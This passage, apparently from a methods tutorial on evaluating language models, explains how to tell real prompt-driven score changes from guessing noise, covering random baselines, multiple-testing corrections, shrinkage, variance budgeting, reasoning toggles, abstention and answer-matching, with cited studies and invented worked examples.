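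where $d$ is the subject's measured change, $\bar{d}$ is the average over all subjects, and $h^2$ is the share of the variation between subjects that is real. Suppose the 57 measured changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 7 points, so their variance is 49. Guessing alone would produce a variance of 37.5, which leaves 11.5 for real differences and makes $h^2$ about 0.23. A subject that rose by 16 points then has an expected true change of just under 4 points.

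The retest has to cover both prompts. If the model only guesses and the evaluator reruns only the new prompt, a 16-point swing will shrink to about 8 points, because the comparison still includes the old prompt's unlucky score. At temperature zero, the retest also needs new items or a new option order, because the model may otherwise repeat its guesses.

### The best of many guessers

Trying many prompts on one set of items raises the score that guessing can reach. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, therefore compare the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ items right, all $t$ guessers do so with probability $F(k)^t$. The expected accuracy of the best guesser is

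$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

because the bracket is the probability that the best guesser gets exactly $k$ right. For 100 two-option items and ten prompts, Yauney and Mimno put it at 57.5%. With four options, the same formula gives these values:

| Prompts tried | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| 200 | 37.4% | 28.8% |

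A single guesser rarely reaches 38% on 100 items, but the best of 200 guessers would do so about 42% of the time.

Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, on 16 tasks of at most 200 items each. They tried up to 200 choices of worked examples for each task and kept the best, using one, two or four examples per prompt. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but 56 of those 255 (22%) fell short of the best random guesser. Five tasks produced 51 of the 56.

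Published results held up better when researchers tried fewer prompts. Yauney and Mimno rechecked scores released with *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), each the best from ten prompts. Of the results above chance, 3.3% failed the recheck on one group of tasks and 6.0% on another. In the formatting study by Sclar and colleagues, which used 320 formats and 1,000 items per task, 9.8% of such results failed.

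The formula assumes that the guessers are independent. Similar prompts often lead a model to the same guess, so 200 prompts may amount to far fewer separate attempts, and the baseline can then be too strict. Yauney and Mimno also used the baseline to predict whether the chosen prompt would beat chance on held-out items. It was right 79% of the time, against 82% for ordinary chance, because it rejected more good prompts, which outweighed its fewer false positives. A score above the baseline shows only that the best prompt did better than guessing, and the original prompt may have been just as good.

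### A replication of five prompting techniques

Trying many prompts and reporting the best result can inflate a finding. EmotionPrompt, a prompting technique from 2023, adds phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to a question. The study that introduced it tried 11 such phrases and claimed a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, found that this claim rested on the best-performing phrase. When they averaged the study's own results over all 11 phrases, the improvement was 4.4% on one group of tasks and 2.6% across all benchmarks.

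They then tried to replicate five techniques on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with 150 hand-checked questions from each of five benchmarks. Emotional phrases and expert roles each raised accuracy by about one percentage point overall, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference on average. None of these overall effects was significant, nor was the effect of describing the user as highly or poorly educated. Repeating the question helped significantly, but only for the two Llama 3 models.

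One step-by-step comparison did reach significance, with Llama 3-70B losing 11.3 points on the benchmark StrategyQA. But that technique was tested on 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so one or two such results would be expected by chance. The replication is also limited because its models were newer than those in most of the original studies, and because 150 questions are too few to rule out a gain of several points for a single model on a single benchmark.

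### Four remedies

Two standard corrections adjust the significance threshold for the number of tests. Both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the $i$-th smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/(m - i + 1)$, stops at the first that exceeds its limit, and accepts the results before it. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $i$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among accepted results (the false-discovery rate) at or below 5%.

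Here are both methods on six invented subjects of 100 items each:

| Subject | Gained | Lost | p-value | Holm limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 5 | 18 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 22 | 14 | 0.24 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 10 | 13 | 0.68 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

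Four subjects are significant without correction. False-discovery control keeps subjects 1 and 2, and Holm's method keeps only subject 1.

Holm's method is better when a single false claim would do damage, such as a claim that an update has harmed a model's medical knowledge. With 57 subjects, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0009, which means a change of about 20 points if the model is guessing on 100 items. False-discovery control is better for choosing subjects to read and retest, where a few false leads do little harm. If the evaluator named one subject in advance as the only one of interest, its result needs no correction.

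Neither method corrects the size of a change. If the evaluator wants the best estimate for every subject, they should pull each one towards the overall mean with the $h^2$ formula above, which statisticians call shrinkage. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) applied shrinkage to the accuracy of language models on subgroups of multiple-choice questions, and reduced the average squared error even with 50 items per group. Clinical researchers have the same problem when they estimate a drug's effect in many groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from pairs of identical trials that shrinkage can predict effects better than the usual separate estimates. But shrinkage also pulls a subject that really did change towards the mean, so it is a poor way to check whether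 a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from one subject.

After a search for the best prompt, the evaluator should confirm the winner on fresh items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing between prompts on the same items biases the winning score, even though nobody has trained the model on the data. The bias can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a prompt truly lowers the score by 6 points, and the measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 6 points. The prompt will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the apparent gain will average about 3 points.

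Setting aside half of a 100-item subject leaves only 50 items for each step, so finding new questions is better. In Ku's LSAT study, for example, a 17-point effect of the prompt on 77 questions disappeared on 1,037 others.

### Items, prompts and repeat runs

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to divide it between more items, more prompts and more repeat runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the choice. For one model at one temperature, it simplifies to

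$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{IP}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{NVR}$$

for $N$ items, $V$ prompts and $R$ repeats. The first term comes from some items being harder than others, and the second from some prompts giving higher scores overall. The third covers prompts that help on some items and hurt on others. The last is the variation between identical runs.

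Suppose a model scores about 70%, and the four variances are 0.12, 0.0009, 0.05 and 0.04. The second figure means that the prompts' overall scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard errors are then:

| Items | Prompts | Repeats | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.7 points |
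| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |

Repeats reduce only the last term, so even unlimited repeats would leave an error of 5.1 points. Unlimited prompts on the same 100 items would leave an error of 3.5 points, because the items might be unusually easy or hard. Unlimited items under one prompt would leave an error of 3.0 points, because the prompt might be unusually good or bad. The items also have to be separate problems. In the templated mathematics problems that Qiu studied, the template accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success between variants, so more variants of one template added little information.

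Messing measured these components for three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the score, and the prompt terms for only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. Messing also simulated different ways of allocating the same budget. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding questions first and then prompts.

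*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than half of the variance on MMLU to the prompt, which seems to contradict this. But it measured how often the mark on a single item changed, whereas Messing measured the variance of the average score, where gains on some items cancel losses on others. In the invented example above, 43% of the variance in single answers is within items, although the prompts' overall scores are fairly close. *Brittlebench* also used harsher changes, such as typos and split words, and ran each version only once, so its figure includes variation that would occur even between identical runs.

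A scoring error can make differences between prompts look much larger than they are. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which did not ask for a letter as the answer, because many of the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

Which components matter also depends on the question. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, separates errors that change a ranking from errors that shift every score together. A prompt that lowers every model's score by 3 points makes each score misleading but doesn't change the ranking.

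### How stable are prompt rankings?

If prompts differ only slightly, the one that scores best on one sample of items may not score best on the next. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of MMLU items. The correlations below measure how closely the rankings from two samples agree, averaged over all pairs of samples. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same.

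| Model | Rank correlation, 50 items | Rank correlation, 200 items | Different winners in five samples of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.48 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.86 | 4 |

With 200 items, the overall ranking of prompts was fairly stable across samples, but the top prompt varied. For Qwen2.5-7B, only one in ten pairs of samples had the same best prompt. Du and colleagues explain that the poor prompts consistently ranked low, while the good ones scored too closely to separate. They also say that rankings were steadier on MMLU than on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but with 200 items this held only for Qwen2.5-7B.

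They tried to improve the choice of prompt by subtracting a penalty from each prompt's average score, with a larger penalty for prompts whose scores varied more between samples. On MMLU, this made little consistent difference to accuracy on a held-out sample. For Mistral-7B, it lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.4% with 100 items and raised it from 56.8% to 57.3% with 200.

Rankings of models can be just as uncertain. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted a prompt's structure, then resampled the prompts many times. The lowest-ranked model kept its place in 99% of the resamples, but each of the top two did so in only 68%. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases.

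### Average, range or best prompt

Researchers disagree about which score to report when they have tested several prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the intended use. They compared instruction-tuned models on 39 tasks, using more than 100 paraphrases of the instruction for most tasks, and found that which model ranked best often depended on the measure. On one benchmark, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each used its best instruction, but fell behind on average because they scored very low with many of the paraphrases.

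They recommend the average for developers presenting a new model, since it shows how well the model performs across varied wording. For a company building one application with a fixed prompt, they recommend the score of the best prompt. They also propose a combined score, which is the best score multiplied by one minus the gap between best and average. A model with a best score of 80% and an average of 60% gets $0.80 \times (1 - 0.20) = 0.64$. The combined score suits a product such as a chatbot, which needs both a high best score and reliable results under other wordings.

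Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that models should be compared using the best prompt for each. Companies usually tune a prompt to their chosen model, so a comparison under one fixed prompt may favour the wrong model. They optimized the instructions for each of five 2024 models on eight datasets, then scored the models on separate test items. On MMLU, three of the ten pairs of models changed order after optimization, and a different model came first. However, they ran each optimization only once, so luck in the search may explain some of these changes.

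Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, argues for reporting the range of scores. Parupudi ran 12 open models on 3,679 items from four benchmarks under 26 reasonable set-ups, which varied the option order, the format and the scoring method. The model gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the set-up. Four models came first under at least one set-up, but two of them did so under only one set-up each, with leads of one item and three items.

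The range shows how much a result depends on choices the evaluator could have made differently. But it grows with the number of set-ups, and a single bad set-up can determine it. In Parupudi's grid, the scoring method mattered more than format or option order, which fits Hua and colleagues' argument that much apparent prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. A range is therefore most informative when every set-up uses the same sound scoring method and the evaluator reports the number of set-ups.

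Parupudi also found that neighbouring models on the leaderboard tied on the items that both answered stably, and concluded that unstable items create the ranking. The tie is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a stable item can separate two models only if one gets it right under all 26 set-ups and the other gets it wrong under all 26. That will rarely happen between models of similar ability.

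The average score across several prompts is usually the right measure of whether a kind of wording helps. In the earlier test of adding "Please", that means comparing the average score for several polite instructions with the average for several neutral ones. Comparing the best polite prompt with a single neutral one would favour politeness even if it had no effect.

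## Recognising a real change in what the model does

If a new prompt still scores higher after the evaluator has ruled out scoring errors, lucky guesses, letter preferences and a search through many prompts, the model is probably doing something differently. The new prompt may let it use an ability that it did not use with the old one, or one of the prompts may deny it a resource, such as space to write out its reasoning. The model's behaviour may also change while its ability stays the same, for example if it more often declines to answer. Or the edit may have created a different task by replacing or removing the answer options.

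### How a fixed model can do better

What a model computes depends on the order of the text it receives. Most language models are causal, meaning they process each token using only the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes every name before it reaches the question, so it cannot single out the 25th name while processing the list.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models the whole prompt twice, so the second copy of the list came after the first copy of the question. On the task with 50 names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21.3% to 97.3%, although the second copy contained no new information.

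Repeating the prompt significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and lowered it in none, across seven models and ten benchmark set-ups with reasoning off. The significance threshold was 10%, so chance alone would have produced three or four significant results in each direction. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, which rules out length as the cause. On multiple-choice items, the gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the explanation predicts. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in only five of 28 tests and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway.

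*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question in reading comprehension tests brought no significant improvement. That may be because the passage appeared only once, so the model could not process it again with the question already in context.

Written reasoning helps in a different way. A model that must answer with a letter immediately has little room for a calculation with several steps. If it can write the steps down, it can use each one in the next. For example, to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, it can write that 100 − 25 is 75 and then add one.

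### Signs of a real change

| Sign of a real change | What guessing would usually produce |
|---|---|
| Gains clearly exceed losses | Similar numbers of gains and losses |
| The same items improve under several paraphrases and option orders | Different items improve each time |
| The effect holds on fresh items | The effect shrinks towards zero |
| The probability of the correct option rises, even where the choice stays the same | Probabilities move both ways and average out |
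| The effect appears in another answer format | Almost no correct answers when the model has no options to pick from |

The second sign is powerful because a lucky improvement rarely repeats on the same item. A model that picks at random among four options has a 3/16 chance of going from wrong to right on an item when the evaluator switches prompts. If the evaluator repeats the comparison three times, with a new paraphrase and option order each time, the chance that the item improves all three times is about 0.7%, so on average fewer than one item in 100 should do so by luck.

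For the fourth sign, the evaluator can average the change in the log-odds of the correct option:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{q'_i}{1-q'_i}-\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}\right]$$

Here $q_i$ and $q'_i$ are the probabilities of the correct option on item $i$ under the old and new prompts, each averaged over the option orders. If the correct option's probability rises from 20% to 40% while a wrong option stays at 50%, the answer is still wrong, but the average records the improvement. A prompt that only makes the model more confident raises the log-odds of the correct option on items the model already gets right and lowers them on items it gets wrong, so the evaluator should look at those two groups separately. When the model writes out its reasoning, the probability of the final letter mostly reflects what the model has just written, so the share of correct answers over repeated runs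 is a better measure.

A real change need not show every sign. A prompt that helps a model compare options will have no effect on questions without options, and a change that affects only a few items may be too small to detect on a new set of items.

### Switching reasoning on

Hanna and Feng compared their letter-only prompt with one that first asked for brief step-by-step reasoning. The table gives their results on 1,140 MMLU items. The predicted flip rates are calculated here from each model's accuracy with reasoning, using the know-or-guess model as before. The last column gives the number of items, out of a sample of 100, on which the model's choice varied across four identical requests.

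| Model | Accuracy, letter only | Accuracy, with reasoning | Gained | Lost | Predicted flip rate, with reasoning | Observed flip rate, with reasoning | Varied between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 89.1% | 115 | 32 | 14.3% | 13.1% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 86.8% | 98 | 72 | 17.4% | 21.3% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.3% | 89 | 78 | 32.5% | 33.8% | 21 |
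| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 65.6% | 193 | 119 | 45.1% | 53.3% | 27 |

GPT-4.1 mini is the clear case of a real change. Its accuracy rose by 7.3 points, with more than three gains for every loss. Its flip rate fell by 7.2 points, to about the level the know-or-guess model predicts for the higher accuracy. Reasoning seems to have turned many of its unstable answers into stable, correct ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 got 87.2% of its readable answers right both with and without reasoning. Its apparent gain of 2.3 points with reasoning came from the form of its replies, since 29 more of them were readable.

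The result for Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. Its score rose by 6.5 points, and a split of 193 gains to 119 losses would be very unlikely if the prompts were equally good (p ≈ 0.00003). If reasoning had only turned guesses into known items, the flip rate would have fallen by about 8.5 points. It fell by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.6 to a rise of 1.6.

Variation between identical runs explains part of this. When the options stayed in the same order, Llama's answers varied on 27 of 100 items with reasoning and on 10 of 100 when it gave only a letter. But the same pattern appeared on ARC-Challenge, where Llama gained 6.4 points and its flip rate was 31.2%, about ten points above the prediction, even though identical runs with reasoning varied on only 7 of 100 items.

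A better explanation is that Llama's reasoning often works but sometimes goes wrong. If a model has an 80% chance of solving an item in each of four orders, its accuracy on such items is 80%, but it will flip on about 59% of them ($1 - 0.8^4$). Majority voting supports this explanation. Taking Llama's most common answer over the four orders raised its MMLU accuracy by 5.1 points with reasoning and by 2.8 points without. The unstable answers therefore leaned towards the correct option, as with the small models on the LSAT, and they leaned more strongly when Llama reasoned.

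Reasoning also nearly removed Llama's letter preference. Its RStd, which measures how much accuracy varies with the position of the correct answer, fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. The improvement was therefore real, though it would look small from the flip rate alone.

### Switching reasoning off

Ku ran the opposite experiment on the LSAT, turning off the reasoning that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 normally do before they answer.

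| Model | Questions | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 98.7% | 93.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 77 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,037 | 98.8% | 95.5% | 38 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,037 | 97.9% | 95.4% | 33 | 7 |

The largest drop, almost eight points, amounts to six questions out of 77. The larger set gives smaller but much more reliable estimates, with drops of 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude. These are substantial changes for models so close to a perfect score. GPT-5, for example, went from about 12 wrong answers to about 47, whereas shuffling the options had barely affected its score.

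The losses were also mostly on logical reasoning questions. Claude lost 28 of these and gained three, while on reading comprehension it lost five and gained four. GPT-5 did worse on both, with a somewhat larger drop on logical reasoning. There is no reason to expect this pattern from guessing, but a model that cannot work through the questions should do worst on those that need several steps of inference.

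Telling a model to reply with only a letter can affect models differently. In Hanna and Feng's experiment, that instruction prevented the models from writing any reasoning. Ku's eight models reasoned before giving their letter, and the same kind of instruction made no significant difference on the 1,037 questions. The evaluator therefore has to record both the prompt's wording and whether the model reasons before its visible answer.

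### Declining to answer

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions that three models had already answered. On true/false questions, accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions from ARC and MedQA, the option made little difference. Labelling the true/false options with letters did not remove the effect, so the label format was not the cause.

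Much of the 20-point drop may reflect lost guesses rather than lost ability. If their other answers stayed the same, the models had previously been right on about 57% of the questions they now declined (19.8/34.5), which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing on true/false questions.

Balepur and colleagues recommend scoring methods that let a model abstain and subtract points for wrong answers. With two options and one point off for each wrong answer, a random guess scores zero on average. Under that rule, declining those questions would have lowered the models' scores by about 5 points instead of 20. When two prompts produce different numbers of abstentions, the evaluator should report correct, wrong and declined answers separately. The evaluator can then ask the declined questions again and require a choice, to see whether the model could have answered them.

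### Replacing the correct option

Some perturbations keep the question but change what the model has to do. When Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers", stronger models than the two mentioned earlier also lost a great deal. These are some of their MMLU results in English:

| Model | Original items | Correct option replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
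| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 points |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 points |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78% | 30% | 48 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 11 points |

(The paper gives each drop as a percentage of the original score, so its figure for Claude is 53%.)

These drops are far too large to be noise on a test of this size. The model can answer an original item by recognizing the one correct answer and ignoring the rest, but on a changed item it has to reject every specific answer.

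Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops answer mostly by recall. To support this, they ran the same test on a private set of university entrance questions that models are unlikely to have seen, and the average relative drop was 50%, compared with 57% on MMLU. The smaller drop is consistent with some memorization, but since scores still fell by half on unpublished questions, having seen the test items explains only a small part of the effect.

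Reluctance to choose the catch-all option may explain more of it. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 mathematics problems with five options in which the catch-all was always correct. On the same problems, the model scored 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above", so the wording alone accounts for the gap. With eleven options, both versions scored about 12%.

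How often a model picks "none of the above" also depends on how plausible the other options are. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists given to models built for quick decisions, and added "none of the above". The models picked it 93% to 100% of the time when the remaining choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset. When the remaining choices were the item's own wrong choices, the models picked it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and only 7% to 37% of the time on a set of European human rights cases.

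Another weakness of a test in which "none" is always correct is that a model could score 100% by choosing it every time. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* avoided this by making "none" correct on only a quarter of four-option items and substituting it for a wrong option on the rest. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose "none" on 58% of the items where it was correct and avoided it on 94% of the items where it was wrong, so it was using the option selectively.

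In the same study, when models saw only the options, those trained to reason chose "none" 56% of the time and the others 30%. The reasoning models' written reasoning suggested that they often treated the item as a trick question. Some of o3-mini's and DeepSeek-R1-70B's advantage in the replacement test may therefore come from a greater tendency to choose "none".

### Adding or removing options

Adding wrong options lowers the score of any model that sometimes guesses. A model that knows 40% of the items and guesses on the rest will score on average 55% with four options and 46% with ten, so its score can drop nine points without any change in knowledge. The added options can also contain clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It reached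 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and they evidently differ from the correct ones in ways a model can learn.

Removing the options makes a much larger difference. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to produce an answer themselves. Reasoning models worked out an answer and then picked the nearest option in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with the options and wrong without them.

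### Checking the change without options

An evaluator can use free-response questions to check whether a prompt really helps, as long as both prompts get the same treatment. A model can rarely guess the correct answer when it has no list to choose from, so far fewer gains and losses come from guessing.

Chandak and colleagues propose a scoring method called answer matching. The model gets only the question and writes an answer. A second model gets the question, the written answer and the correct answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. To test the method, the researchers measured how well several scoring methods agreed with a trusted mark on each item. They used Scott's π, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

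On a set of hard mathematics problems, ordinary multiple choice had a π of only 0.26, mostly because the model picked correct options for problems it could not solve unaided. Answer matching had a π of 0.97, even with a small model doing the matching. A third method, which asked the model to judge each option separately as true or false, had a π of only 0.43. Its overall accuracy of about 50% was close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods disagreed about which problems the model had solved.

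On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent models judged whether a response matched the reference answer about as consistently as two human graders did. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% when models had to answer without seeing the multiple-choice options, and some models changed places in the ranking.

The method works only for questions with a single, specific answer. Some questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", make no sense without the options, and others have several good answers. Fewer than half of the originals remained after Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, and these were skewed towards science and mathematics. The researchers did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by answering vaguely or giving several answers at once.

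Hanna and Feng's results show how much a score can depend on the matcher. GPT-4.1 mini first answered the MMLU items without seeing the options. The score was 81.6% when the same model then chose the option closest to each saved answer, and 46.7% when a text-similarity program did the matching. The higher figure may be too high, because the matching model saw the question and all the options and could have answered the question again instead of matching. A matcher that sees only the correct answer avoids that problem.

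If a gain appears both with and without answer options, the new prompt probably helps the model find answers. If it appears only with options, the prompt may help the model choose between answers it could not produce. Balepur and colleagues treat these as separate skills, so a gain in choosing can be real without carrying over to the open questions most users ask.

### Knowledge hidden by a low score

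A model that scores near chance under one prompt may still have the knowledge or skill being tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's 21% on the list of names would have looked like inability if nobody had tried repeating the prompt. A developer who has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model therefore needs to test the model with several prompts, with reasoning allowed, and in more than one answer format.

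A test for guessing can also miss small amounts of knowledge. A model that knows the answers to 10 of 100 four-option items and guesses on the rest will score 32.5% on average. Rejecting pure guessing at the 5% significance level requires a score of at least 33%, so the test would miss this model's knowledge about half the time.

An average can hide a real improvement in the same way. Suppose a model knows six of 100 items under the old prompt and 14 under the new one, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score rises only six points, from 29.5% to 35.5%, because it would already have guessed two of the eight newly solved items correctly on average. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.8 points from guessing alone, so the evaluator could easily see no gain.

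### A worked case

Suppose that this is what lies behind the rise from 30% to 38%, and that the new prompt asks the model to show its working. The evaluator writes three paraphrases of each prompt and runs each one in all four rotations of the options, which gives 12 answers per item under each prompt. These are invented results:

| Check | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first run | 30% | 38% |
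| Mean accuracy over 12 runs | 29.5% | 35.5% |
| Items right in at least 10 of 12 runs | 6 | 14 |
| Mean accuracy over 12 runs on 200 fresh items | 30.1% | 35.8% |
| Correct without options, on 60 suitable items | 4 | 8 |

Averaging over 12 runs reduces the standard deviation of the difference due to luck from 5.8 points to 1.7, so a gain of six points is now more than three standard deviations. The individual items give even stronger evidence. A guesser would get a given item right in at least 10 of 12 runs only about once in 27,000 attempts, so the model is almost certainly not guessing on the eight new items. The improvement is about the same size on the fresh items, which the evaluator did not use to find the effect. The free-response result adds only a little evidence, because even if the model gained four items and lost none, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.125.

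The evaluator then reads the eight items to find out what kind of change it was. If the new wording gives away part of the answer, the questions have become easier. If all eight are calculations with several steps, the request to show working is the more likely cause. The evaluator can test this by deleting only that request from the new wording. If the model goes back to guessing on those eight items, it could do the calculations all along but needed to write them out.
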